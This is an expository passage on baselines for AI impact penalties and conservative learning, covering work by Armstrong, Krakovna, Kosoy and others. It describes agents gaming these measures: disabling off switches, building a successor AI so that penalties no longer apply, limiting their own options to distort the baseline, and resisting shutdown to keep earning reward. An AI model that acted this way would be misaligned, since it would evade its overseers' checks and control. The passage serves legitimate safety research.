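People can discuss a baseline like OpenAI's in ordinary language. An AI that has to compare its own effects with a baseline needs a mathematical definition. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed one. They wanted an AI that would cure a patient's cancer or filter someone's spam without changing the world in any other important way, and they gave it the objective

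$$U = u - \mu R.$$

Here u is the AI's task, R is a penalty for the size of its impact on the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. Impact has to be measured against a baseline, and Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which nobody ever successfully turns the AI on.

The designers have built the AI and intend to use it. But if the AI is sure to start, the probability of a flood given that it didn't start is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. So Armstrong and Levinstein send the starting signal along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. They write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that it doesn't. The baseline is the probability distribution over worlds given ¬X. The chance of ¬X can be as small as the designers like, provided it isn't zero, because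 a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is.

One of their proposals for R is close to the net difference. It takes a large set of utility functions u′, covering more or less everything people might care about, and looks for the one on which the AI makes the most difference. Leaving out a refinement about additional evidence, the penalty is

$$R = \max_{u'} \big|\, E[u' \mid X] - E[u' \mid \neg X] \,\big|.$$

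Each term is the absolute value of the net difference for one value function, so an AI that ended a famine could incur the same penalty as one that started one. Armstrong and Levinstein would rather penalise only bad effects, but they think nobody can define those in advance, so they penalise all large effects and then make exceptions for the ones they want.

Another proposal is to seal the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is on. Boxing is usually used to stop an AI from acting, but here it is meant to ensure that any visible difference between X and ¬X comes from the AI's decisions and not from its existence. A placebo serves much the same purpose in a drug trial. A decision about deployment, though, should also count the effects of the AI's existence. If news of a working system leads investors to fund copies of it, that is a consequence of running it.

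### Conditioning on the AI being off

Calculating the net difference requires the value of the world *if someone keeps the AI off*. Armstrong and Levinstein instead use its value *given that the AI is off*. They do this for simplicity, and say that a counterfactual may be better for anyone interested in what turning the AI on causes rather than what it is evidence of.

If the gas is the only thing that can block the signal, and the gas affects nothing else, the two notions agree, because the gas works like a coin toss. They come apart when the signal can fail for other reasons. Suppose the gas blocks it once in a million attempts, but a power cut across the city would also block it, with a probability of nine in a million. Without the AI, the city is worth 100 on an ordinary day and 20 during a power cut. Given that the AI is off, there is a 90% chance of a power cut, so the conditional baseline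 is

$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 100 = 28.$$

If someone decides to leave the AI off, the city is worth almost exactly 100. If running the AI leads to an outcome worth 90, its net difference is 62 by the first method and about −10 by the second. The 62 includes the benefit of avoiding a power cut that the AI has nothing to do with.

Making the gas less reliable would mostly solve this. If it blocked the signal once in a hundred attempts, a power cut would explain fewer than one failure in a thousand, and the conditional baseline would rise to about 99.9. Armstrong and Levinstein want an AI that is almost certain to start, but this conflicts with the need for a clean comparison, because the rarer the intended failure is, the more likely it is that any actual failure has a different cause.

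### People will try again

A failed start also has consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein note that people who see that the AI hasn't started will probably try again. They may also doubt their own estimates, since they have just seen something happen that they gave a one-in-a-million chance.

Suppose that running a certain AI is worth −10 and never running it is worth 0. If people retry after a failure with probability 0.9, and the second attempt turns out like the first would have, the world in which the signal fails is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The net difference is then −1, not −10. In general, with R for the value of running the AI, N for the value of never running it and q for the probability of a retry,

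$$\Delta = R - \big(qR + (1-q)N\big) = (1-q)(R - N).$$

The difference between running and not running the AI keeps the same sign, but it shrinks toward zero as retries become more likely. This weakens an impact penalty, because when the probability of a retry, q, is 0.9, the AI can do ten times as much damage for the same penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that designers could stop the AI from considering later attempts, but they leave the details to other work.

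The net difference can even change sign if people learn something from the failure. Suppose running the AI is worth 5, but after a failed start engineers would find and fix a bug, making the AI worth 8. With the same 90% chance of a retry, the baseline is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the net difference from running the AI is 5 − 7.2 = −2.2. Running it is still better by 5 than never running any version.

Whether "not running the AI" should include later attempts to run it depends on who is deciding. Someone who can keep the AI off for good should leave those attempts out, but someone who controls only today's attempt should include them, because colleagues could still start the AI tomorrow. Turner's definition of non-obstruction leaves them out.

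### Stand-ins and other AIs

When Armstrong and Levinstein let the AI send people messages, they have to decide what replaces it when it is off. If nothing else can send a message, any coherent message proves that the AI is on, so the worlds with and without it differ in an obvious way. They therefore add a stand-in (a random generator, a chatbot or a human) that writes the message when the AI is off. In one of their examples, the AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and a random process picks one if the AI is off. The random process finds the best stock with probability 1/1,000. The AI finds it far more often, but people could have received the same advice without it.

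We also have to decide which other AIs are off in the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that can deflect it. One AI, Alice, calculates the laser's horizontal aim, and another, Bob, calculates its vertical aim. Each has to keep its impact low on the assumption that the other is off. If Bob is off, the laser will miss however well Alice does, so giving the right coordinate has almost no impact and Alice can give it. The same is true for Bob, so together they deflect the asteroid.

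In this case the designers want the combined effect, but the same reasoning can hide combined harm. Two trading systems might each be harmless while the other is off but crash the market when both are on. A regulator who assessed each system on the assumption that the other was off would approve both. Armstrong and Levinstein list this among the known problems with their approach.

### Three baselines for training an agent

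The most careful experiments on baselines come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If the reward covers only the task, the agent may do damage along the way. For example, an agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly will break a vase that stands on the shortest path. Forbidding all irreversible changes would be too strict, because some tasks require them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs.

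Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore let the agent weigh the task against a penalty. At each step t, the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

The first term is the reward for the task. The function d measures how far the new state $s_{t+1}$ is from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and β sets how much that distance counts. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the agent saves by walking through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

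Krakovna and colleagues compare three baseline states. For an agent that has taken ten actions, they are:

- *Starting state*: the world as it was before the first action.
- *Inaction*: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing all ten times.
- *Stepwise inaction*: the world as it would be now if the agent had taken the first nine actions and then done nothing.

They combine these with three ways of measuring the distance, all of which use *reachability* or a closely related measure. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if the agent can never get there, and in between if getting there takes time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Without discounting, every state the agent can reach with certainty has a reachability of 1.

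*Unreachability* is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. It is a crude measure, because once the agent has broken one vase it can't get back to the baseline, and the penalty is already at its maximum. Breaking another ninety-nine costs nothing extra. *Relative reachability* looks at every possible state s and averages the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big).$$

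Here |𝒮| is the number of states and R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x. If there are four states, and breaking the vase makes two of them unreachable, the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The third measure, *attainable utility*, averages the changes in how much reward the agent could collect for a range of other goals. It is measured for the agent, as a proxy for anyone who might later want to use the same room, whereas in Turner's donut game it was measured for a person.

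The last two measures can count only losses, as the formula above does, or changes in either direction.

### Sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in tiny grid worlds. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. One route leaves the sushi alone and another knocks it off the belt, and both take the same number of steps. Knocking the dish off is an example of *interference*, which means preventing something that would otherwise have happened, when the task doesn't require it.

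In the second world, a vase moves along a belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. It should then leave the vase alone, but it has time to put it back after earning the reward. Putting it back would be *offsetting*, which means undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline.

| Baseline | Interference with the sushi | Offsetting with the vase |
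| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Yes with relative reachability and attainable utility, no with unreachability | No |
| Inaction | No | Yes with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalized for every change since the beginning, whoever causes it. The sushi starts out uneaten, so once someone eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state with uneaten sushi and is penalized for that. Knocking the dish off the belt keeps those states reachable and takes no extra time, so the agent does this and stops the person from eating the sushi. Unreachability avoided this only by accident, because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty therefore stays at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

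The inaction baseline removes this problem because the person eats the sushi there too. But in the world with the vase, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks if the agent does nothing. Rescuing the vase therefore makes the agent's world differ from the baseline, where the vase is broken. Suppose the penalty for this difference is 2 per step and ten steps remain. Leaving the vase off the belt adds a penalty of 20, whereas putting it back lets it break, and the penalty soon falls to zero. The agent keeps its reward of 50 either way, so it puts the vase back.

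Offsetting happened with the discounted forms of unreachability and relative reachability, and with every measure that counted changes in both directions. The undiscounted measures that counted only losses avoided it. Under those measures, the agent had no penalty to escape after lifting the vase off the belt, because it could always put the vase back and so had lost no options permanently. Discounted attainable utility, counting only losses, avoided offsetting in some runs. Krakovna and colleagues think this was probably because the training hadn't settled.

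The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because it penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it. One step after the rescue, the baseline already includes the rescued vase, so putting the vase back would be a new change, with a new penalty and no new reward.

The scores run from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, averaged over 20 runs. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. So in these two worlds, a penalty meant to make the agent safer reduced its score to 0 when the penalty used the wrong baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that worked best, so bad tuning can't explain this. The results are less informative about how often such failures would occur elsewhere, because these worlds were designed to provoke them and the agent had a perfect simulator of what would happen if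 it did nothing.

Results from a third world confirmed that a good baseline can't make up for a bad measure. In this world, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. The agent took that route with unreachability, whichever baseline it used, but took the longer route with the other two measures.

In a fourth world, the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both losses and gains left it alone. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off, so an agent that stays on loses no options compared with the baseline and gains several. Penalizing gains too discourages disabling the switch, but it also discourages improvements people want.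 Agents whose penalties used the starting state as the baseline also left the switch alone.

### Effects that come later

The simplest form of stepwise inaction has a serious gap, because it can miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is still whole. By the time it hits the ground, the agent has taken several more actions, and the vase would break whether or not the agent did anything at that moment. The baseline therefore includes the broken vase, and the agent is never penalized for it.

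Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by using *inaction rollouts*, which predict what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. They compare a rollout from the agent's actual state with one from the baseline state. If the agent has just let go of the vase, the vase breaks in the first rollout but not in the second, so the agent is penalized immediately. An earlier method compared the two rollouts at a single future moment and missed anything that happened after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future moment, giving less weight to later ones.

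Rollouts create a new problem. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of a car that has to drive along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the car accelerates, it keeps rolling unless it brakes. When it accelerates, the rollout predicts that it will hit the pedestrian, so the agent gets the penalty then and keeps it whatever it does next. At the light, doing nothing means driving on, so hitting the pedestrian matches the baseline and adds no further penalty. Braking departs from the baseline and probably does add a penalty, so the agent runs the red light.

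*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives another example of this. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. Suppose the broken vase carries a penalty of 10. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel it. With the inaction baseline, the agent receives the penalty only if the vase breaks. It receives none if it closes the door in time, because the vase would also be unbroken if the agent had stayed at home.

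Closing the door and braking are both forms of offsetting, which means the agent undoes an effect of its earlier actions. Offsetting is fine if that effect was only a means to the goal, such as opening the door to get to the shop, but not if it was the purpose of the task, such as saving the vase from the conveyor belt. The agent has an incentive to do both kinds of offsetting under the inaction baseline, and neither under stepwise inaction.

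Krakovna responds, in both the post and the 2020 paper, by going back to the inaction baseline. The post suggests using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting, by giving it to the agent for every moment the vase is intact and not just once for the rescue. If that isn't possible, the designer can restart the baseline each time the agent earns a reward, so that after the rescue, "doing nothing" means doing nothing from that point on.

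Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the agent for every moment its task stays complete. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear end point. And an agent that keeps collecting reward after it has finished gains a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline. The last objection seems the most serious, since an agent that resists shutdown is a worse problem than a broken vase.

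### What would happen, or what would be safe

These examples reflect a disagreement about what a baseline is for. According to the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a baseline represents what happens by default, not a safe course of action. If doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent hasn't caused that outcome. In reply to a commenter on the forum post, Vika compared doing nothing to never being deployed. If someone dies while the agent is in storage, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

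The 2020 paper also turns this idea into a definition of interference. Take away the reward for the task, so that only the reward for avoiding side effects remains. The agent has an *interference incentive* if some policy now earns more than the baseline policy does:

$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

W is a policy's expected total reward from the starting state $s_0$, and π′ is the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If the agent has no task, it should have no reason to depart from the baseline.

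To meet this condition, Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for being able to carry out possible future tasks, but only to the extent that an imaginary agent that had followed the baseline could also carry them out. If the real agent could finish a task in three steps and the imaginary one in five, the real agent gets credit as if it needed five. In the baseline, the person eats the sushi, so the imaginary agent can't do anything with it, and the real agent gets no credit for saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without randomness.

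Lindner and colleagues, by contrast, want the baseline to be a safe policy. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but probably leads to a crash for an agent driving on a motorway. The 2018 paper gives an example of how this can harm training. On a winding road, a car will crash whenever its driver stops acting, so an agent that uses stepwise inaction gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define without referring to the particular task. Measuring from the start of the episode doesn't always help either, since an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

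Lindner and colleagues have the better case when the goal is to train a driver, because almost any driving looks acceptable compared with a disastrous baseline. To estimate a net difference, though, the baseline has to be what would really happen without the AI. The dam warning system in the first section looked worthwhile only because the dam was going to fail. If it were compared with a safe world in which the dam holds, it would appear to have caused a flood.

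### Agents that change their own baseline

If the baseline depends on what the agent could have done, the agent has a reason to change its own options. Stuart Armstrong found an example in a grid world with a blue button and a red one. A robot earns reward for reaching the blue button and is penalized whenever a step changes how quickly it could reach the red one, which it has no reason to press. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot must choose between a short route with a large penalty and a long route with a small one.

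Now suppose the red button lies to the south, and the robot can disable its own ability to move south for a while. Doing this incurs a small penalty once. After that, the earliest it could press the red button is when the block ends, wherever it walks in the meantime, so it takes the short route with no further penalty. The robot was never going to go south, so the block changes only the comparison, not what the robot does.

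Armstrong describes this as *time inconsistency*, meaning that an agent would give something up now to limit its own later choices. It affects penalties that use the starting state, inaction or stepwise inaction as a baseline. The block can also be treated as part of the world, so that the agent moves to a state in which some actions don't work. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong answers that the two descriptions are almost completely equivalent. The agent counts as consistent under the second description, but it still prevents its later self from doing certain things.

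An agent can avoid the penalty under stepwise inaction more completely by building a second AI to do its work. If the first agent then does nothing, its behaviour matches the baseline at every step, so the penalty is zero whatever the second AI does. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that this defeats every impact measure that uses this baseline. Rollouts can still penalize the agent when it builds the second AI, but only for the effects predicted at that moment. In the inaction baseline, the second AI never exists, so everything it does counts as a difference. Building it therefore gains the agent nothing, provided that the measure refers to the state of the world and not to the agent's own abilities.

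The water AI in the previous section also changed the baseline for its own shutdown, though it had no penalty to avoid.

### Matching the baseline to the decision

Each baseline suits a different decision, and the options that are still open determine which one applies.

| Decision | Baseline |
| --- | --- |
| Whether to pay for building an AI | Never built, with the money and staff doing something else |
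| Whether to switch on a finished AI | Never switched on, with whatever would do its job, and with any retries the decision-maker can't prevent |
| Whether to release a model that staff already use | Used only inside the company, while customers keep the previous model |
| Whether an installed AI should act or only stand by | Left idle |
| Whether to keep using an AI that people rely on | Shut down now, including the cost of handing over its work |
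| Whether adopting it was a mistake | Never switched on, followed forward to the present |

The table leaves out the starting state, the world before the AI arrived, because it isn't a way of not running the AI. If we compared the present with that world, we would attribute to the AI everything else that changed in the meantime. For example, a hospital that installs an AI in winter will count fewer deaths in summer, partly because the flu season is over.

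Stepwise inaction is also absent, although it did best in the 2018 experiments. It solved a problem that mostly comes from penalising any departure from the baseline. In the world with the conveyor belt, suppose an intact vase is worth 10 and a broken one 0. Against the inaction baseline, leaving the rescued vase alone has a net difference of 10, and putting it back has a net difference of 0. Penalising departures from this baseline led agents to break the vase in training, because the rescue counted as a disturbance. The net difference uses the same baseline but counts the rescue as a benefit, so it correctly scores breaking the vase lower than leaving it alone.

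The choice between inaction and stepwise inaction also matters less once gains count along with losses. Write W(s) for the expected value of the world if the agent does nothing from state s onward. Judged against doing nothing at that step, an action that leads from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ has a net difference of W($s_{t+1}$) − W($s_t$). Adding these up over T steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(W(s_{t+1}) - W(s_t)\big) = W(s_T) - W(s_0),$$

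because everything in between cancels. The right side compares what the agent did with doing nothing from the start, which is the inaction baseline. In the example with the front door, opening it contributes −10 and closing it contributes +10, for a total of 0. The stepwise penalty went wrong because it charged for the first and gave no credit for the second.

A suitable "do nothing" action for training can still be the wrong alternative for a deployment decision. Suppose a driverless taxi has 1 expected accident per thousand trips, a taxi with a human driver has 0.8, and a car with nobody steering has 500. Compared with the car nobody is steering, the driverless taxi prevents 499 accidents per thousand trips. But if a city refuses to license it, humans will drive the taxis, and compared with them the driverless taxi causes 0.2 more accidents per thousand trips.

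## Methods that guarantee results no worse than the baseline

Once someone has chosen a baseline, designers can try to build an AI that provably does no worse, or only slightly worse. In the methods below, the baseline is an existing way of acting, such as a person working alone or a company's current software. The AI departs from it only where it has good reason to expect an improvement.

### The Hippocratic principle

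In March 2021 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed the *Hippocratic principle*: an AI should not make things worse, in expectation by the user's beliefs, than letting the user handle them alone. Kosoy imagines a user and an AI who share one set of controls, such as a keyboard. At every step the AI either acts or hands control to the user. The formal condition is

$$\forall T:\quad E_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(E_{\pi^u_\upsilon\mu_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)] - E_{\pi^a\mu_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)_+\Big] \le \epsilon.$$

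- υ is a "universe", meaning one complete hypothesis about how the world works and what the user wants and does.
- ζ is the AI's prior, the probability it gives to each universe before it starts.
- $\pi^u_\upsilon$ is the user's policy in universe υ, and $\pi^a$ is the AI's policy.
- $\mu_\upsilon$ is the environment in universe υ, which determines what follows from each action.
- T is the event at which someone measures the outcome. The condition must hold for every choice of T.
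- $V_\upsilon(T)$ is the value of the world after T, as the user sees it.
- $(x)_+$ is x if x is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- ε is a small bound.

The part inside the square brackets is the AI's *shortfall* in one universe, meaning how much worse it does there than the user would do alone. If the AI does better by any amount, the shortfall is zero.

This makes the principle stricter than requiring a positive net difference. Suppose there are two equally likely universes, and the AI gains 10 in one and loses 2 in the other, compared with the user acting alone. The net difference is (10 − 2)/2 = 4, but the expected shortfall is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which would exceed a bound of 0.1. Raising the gain in the first universe to 1,000 wouldn't help. To pass, the AI would have to cut the loss in the second to 0.2 or less, for example by letting the user act until it has worked out which universe it is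 in.

The strictness applies to the AI's ignorance but not to chance events whose odds it knows. If the AI knows that a fair coin will decide between the gain of 10 and the loss of 2, both results belong to the same universe, so they average to a gain of 4 inside the brackets and the shortfall is zero.

An AI can satisfy the condition trivially by always handing control to the user, so Kosoy treats it as a constraint. Among the policies that satisfy it, the AI chooses the one with the highest expected utility for the user. Kosoy also describes the condition as non-obstruction at every moment, for all the values and beliefs the user could plausibly have.

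Kosoy argues for the principle by considering a user who has a Hippocratic AI and is deciding whether to run it or keep thinking about other designs. The user could think about other designs without the AI, so the baseline already includes that option. Running the AI is therefore at least as good, by the user's own beliefs. The argument only works if the AI's model of the user covers that sort of work and the user's beliefs are reasonable.

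### Quantilization

Kosoy's proposal for satisfying the principle relies on *quantilization*, an idea from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what remains. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always picking the best action the person might take.

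Because the quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the probability, it can make any remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. So if c is any cost that can't be negative,

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[c].$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million of the plans a human trader might choose would crash the market. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose such a plan at most one time in 100,000. An agent that maximised profit might choose one every time.

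The bound holds whatever the harm is, which is useful when the designers can't list everything that might go wrong. But it allows up to ten times the trader's risk, so quantilization alone doesn't guarantee a result as good as the baseline. The gains also have to outweigh any added risk.

Repetition makes the bound much weaker. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of ten steps up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when typical actions in the base distribution have very high or very low expected utility.

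### Short manoeuvres and the user's timeline

Kosoy's protocol, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, tries to ensure that the gains do outweigh the risk. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, explains it roughly as follows:

1. The user works on a hard task and regularly reports a *timeline*: the chances of having succeeded, failed or still being at work after an hour, a day or a month, with no more help from the AI.
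2. The AI mostly watches. It learns what the user tends to do and which actions lead to more hopeful reports later.
3. When the AI knows enough, it draws, say, five samples of what the user might do in the next hour. It carries out the one that it predicts will lead to the most hopeful report.
4. After the hour, control returns to the user, who reports a new timeline. The AI can then plan another manoeuvre.

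The danger is *corruption*, which means someone or something has manipulated the user or hacked the reports. A corrupted user might report great optimism while the task is failing, so an AI that maximised reported optimism would have a reason to cause corruption. Kosoy counts corruption as failing the task. If the user's own policy leads to corruption within the hour with probability r, then quantilizing with fraction q raises that probability to at most r/q. With r = 1% and q = 1/5, the bound is 0.01/0.2 = 5%.

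Byrnes's five samples give the same bound. Each has at most a 1% chance of being bad, so the AI has at most a 5% chance of picking a bad one, even if it always mistakes a bad sample for the best.

Suppose the user has a 40% chance of eventually succeeding alone. If the manoeuvre raises this to 50% when nothing goes wrong, the chance of success is at least 0.95 × 50% = 47.5%, and the AI should go ahead. If it only raises it to 42%, the guaranteed minimum is 39.9%, and the AI should leave the user in control.

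The timeline fixes a mistake in an earlier explanation of the protocol, which used the user's chance of eventual success. People mostly want help with tasks they expect to fail at, and if a user has an 80% chance of failing eventually, multiplying by five gives a useless bound of 400%. Byrnes's corrected account instead uses the chance of failing in the short term, such as the next hour, which may be low even for someone who expects to fail in the end.

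The short-term risk has to be very low if the AI does this often. If each manoeuvre carries a 5% risk of corruption, ten could reduce the chance of avoiding it to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the user's hourly risk is 0.01%, five samples raise the risk per manoeuvre to at most 0.05%, and the total risk over ten manoeuvres is at most 0.5%.

### Moves that people misjudge

A commenter on Kosoy's proposal doubted that people's judgements are good enough for this. Chess programs beat people partly by playing moves that many people consider bad. Even when a person and a program agree that a move is good, the person may be wrong about why, and the commenter suspected that this is true of a large share of the moves that look best to both. A quantilizer gives little protection against errors this common.

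Kosoy replied that people can trust a move without understanding it, for example if they know it came from an exhaustive search of the game. Kosoy also explained that, in chess, the protocol would have the AI aim in each manoeuvre for a position that the user would evaluate as good but would need luck to reach alone. Over a whole game, this would lead to much better play than the user's.

This method doesn't lead to the best play the AI is capable of. Kosoy conceded that a Hippocratic AI might not be competitive with an unaligned AI without that constraint, but thought it might still be good enough. That seems right if the user would otherwise work alone, but not if the task is to beat the unconstrained AI.

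The commenter also worried that an AI with a strange long-term aim, such as turning off the stars, could achieve it through steps that each looked human. Kosoy answered that the AI doesn't plan toward a distant goal; in each manoeuvre, it aims only at the user's evaluation when that manoeuvre ends. The commenter accepted this but noted that the approach therefore depends heavily on those evaluations. For example, if a user reports an hourly risk of 0.01% when the true figure is 1%, the real bound is 5%, not 0.05%.

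Byrnes has a different doubt, about the AI that makes the predictions. To help someone who is about to write down a new idea, the AI must already have had the idea and worked out its consequences. Byrnes thinks this requires an AI that sets itself goals and plans how to learn, and that such an AI might by default seize control of its own off switch. Proving that its predictions are accurate would then involve solving most of the alignment problem. Kosoy agreed that the AI needs this kind of learning, which she is trying to formalise, but didn't think this invalidated the approach. The bound on corruption holds if the predictions are accurate or their error has a known limit, but nobody has shown how to get such predictions from a very capable AI.

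### Deferring to a mentor

Kosoy's earlier method, *delegative reinforcement learning*, uses the same shared controls but assumes the person is more reliable. It deals with *traps*, which are mistakes that nobody can recover from. Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees have to try everything, so their proofs assume that there are no traps or that the agent can start again.

In Kosoy's method, the AI takes an action only if it is fairly confident that the human mentor could take it in that situation. Otherwise it lets the mentor act. The method guarantees a limit on *regret*, the amount by which the AI's total score falls short of the best possible score. This goes further than matching the mentor, because the AI approaches the best policy and relies on the mentor less and less often.

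The proof assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action. Byrnes illustrates the first assumption with a mentor who plays Russian roulette and survives. The AI should not conclude that the game is safe and have the mentor play again. The Hippocratic protocol drops the first assumption and only needs the mentor to know roughly how likely a trap is.

Other designs make the agent *pessimistic*. It scores each plan by the worst result it expects under any hypothesis it still finds plausible, and defers to the mentor if the mentor is likely to beat that score. Suppose a plan is worth 10 under a hypothesis with probability 0.9 and −50 under one with probability 0.1, while the mentor would achieve 3. The plan's average is 9 − 5 = 4, so an agent that used averages would act. A pessimistic agent scores the plan at −50 and defers until it has enough evidence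 to rule out the bad hypothesis.

Proofs of this kind usually assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Byrnes points out that this is impossible in the real world, because a true description of the world would have to include the computer that runs the agent. Kosoy developed *infra-Bayesianism* partly to get around this problem. Its hypotheses can predict some things and leave others open.

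### Experimenting on a budget

A company may have no mentor to call on but know how well its current practice works. *Conservative bandits* are algorithms for this situation. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. A conservative algorithm must also ensure, with high probability, that at every round t its total expected payoff so far satisfies

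$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} m_s \ge (1-\alpha)\,m_0\,t.$$

Here $m_s$ is the average payoff of the option it chose in round s, $m_0$ is the default option's average payoff, and α is the fraction the company is willing to lose.

Suppose a shop's usual web page earns 10 a day, and a new page might earn nothing. If α is 10%, the shop's total earnings must always be at least 90% of what the usual page would have earned. The algorithm can't try the new page on the first day, because the total could be 0 and the minimum is 9. After nine days with the usual page, the total is 90. The minimum for day ten is also 90, so the algorithm can try the new page that day even if it earns nothing. If the new page does well, the total stays above the minimum, and the algorithm can experiment again sooner.

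The calculation assumes that we know how bad a single round can get and that the damage stays within that round. One bad day on a web page, for example, costs one day's sales. A trap has no such limit, so this guarantee wouldn't protect anyone from an AI that could do permanent damage on its first try.

### Learning from records

Sometimes even a small experiment is too risky or too slow. The results of a medical treatment may take years to appear, for instance. *Safe policy improvement* therefore uses only records of what happened under the existing policy $\pi_b$. The aim is to find a new policy π such that

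$$P\big(V(\pi) \ge V(\pi_b) - \lambda\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where V is a policy's true expected reward, λ is the loss the designers will tolerate, and δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail.

With enough records, an ordinary learning algorithm already meets this standard. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the number of times N that each action must appear in each state:

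$$N \ge \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the total reward, γ is the discount per step, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. On a grid of 25 squares with four moves, the formula requires about 8.2 million observations of every move in every square if γ is 0.95, $V_{\max}$ is 1, the tolerated loss is 0.1 and δ is 5%.

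Laroche and colleagues' method copies the old policy wherever there are few records. For example, if doctors have treated 1,000 similar patients with three drugs, the algorithm might change how often a drug is used only if that drug has at least 100 records.

| Drug | Share under the old policy | Records | Average result in the records | Share under the new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
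| A | 60% | 600 | 6 | 0% |
| B | 38% | 380 | 7 | 98% |
| C | 2% | 20 | 9 | 2% |

An ordinary algorithm would give everyone drug C based on results from 20 patients. If those patients did well by chance and C is really worth 2, the average falls from 6.3 to 2. The new method still gives C to 2% of patients and gives everyone else B, for an average of 6.9. This improvement of 0.6 over the baseline is the same whatever C is really worth, because the baseline and the new method give C to the same share of patients.

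The theorem still needs a high threshold to guarantee much. In the grid example, with a threshold of 100 records, the tolerated loss is about 57 minus the estimated improvement, though no loss can exceed 2. The practical case for the method therefore depends on experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random sets of records for each test and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs. Their approach beat existing algorithms on both measures in randomly generated environments. Another variant, which can also use rarely tried actions less often than the old policy did, has no such proof but was even safer in the experiments.

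Later work tries to reduce the need for records by exploiting structure in how the environment behaves (*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, 2025). But according to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each action in each state still requires a substantial amount of data.

### Keeping the old policy unless the new one passes a test

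Another approach is to estimate the net difference between the new policy and the old one, and to switch only if the estimate is convincingly positive. Usually this means that the *lower confidence bound*, a figure the true difference will exceed with, say, 95% probability, must be above zero.

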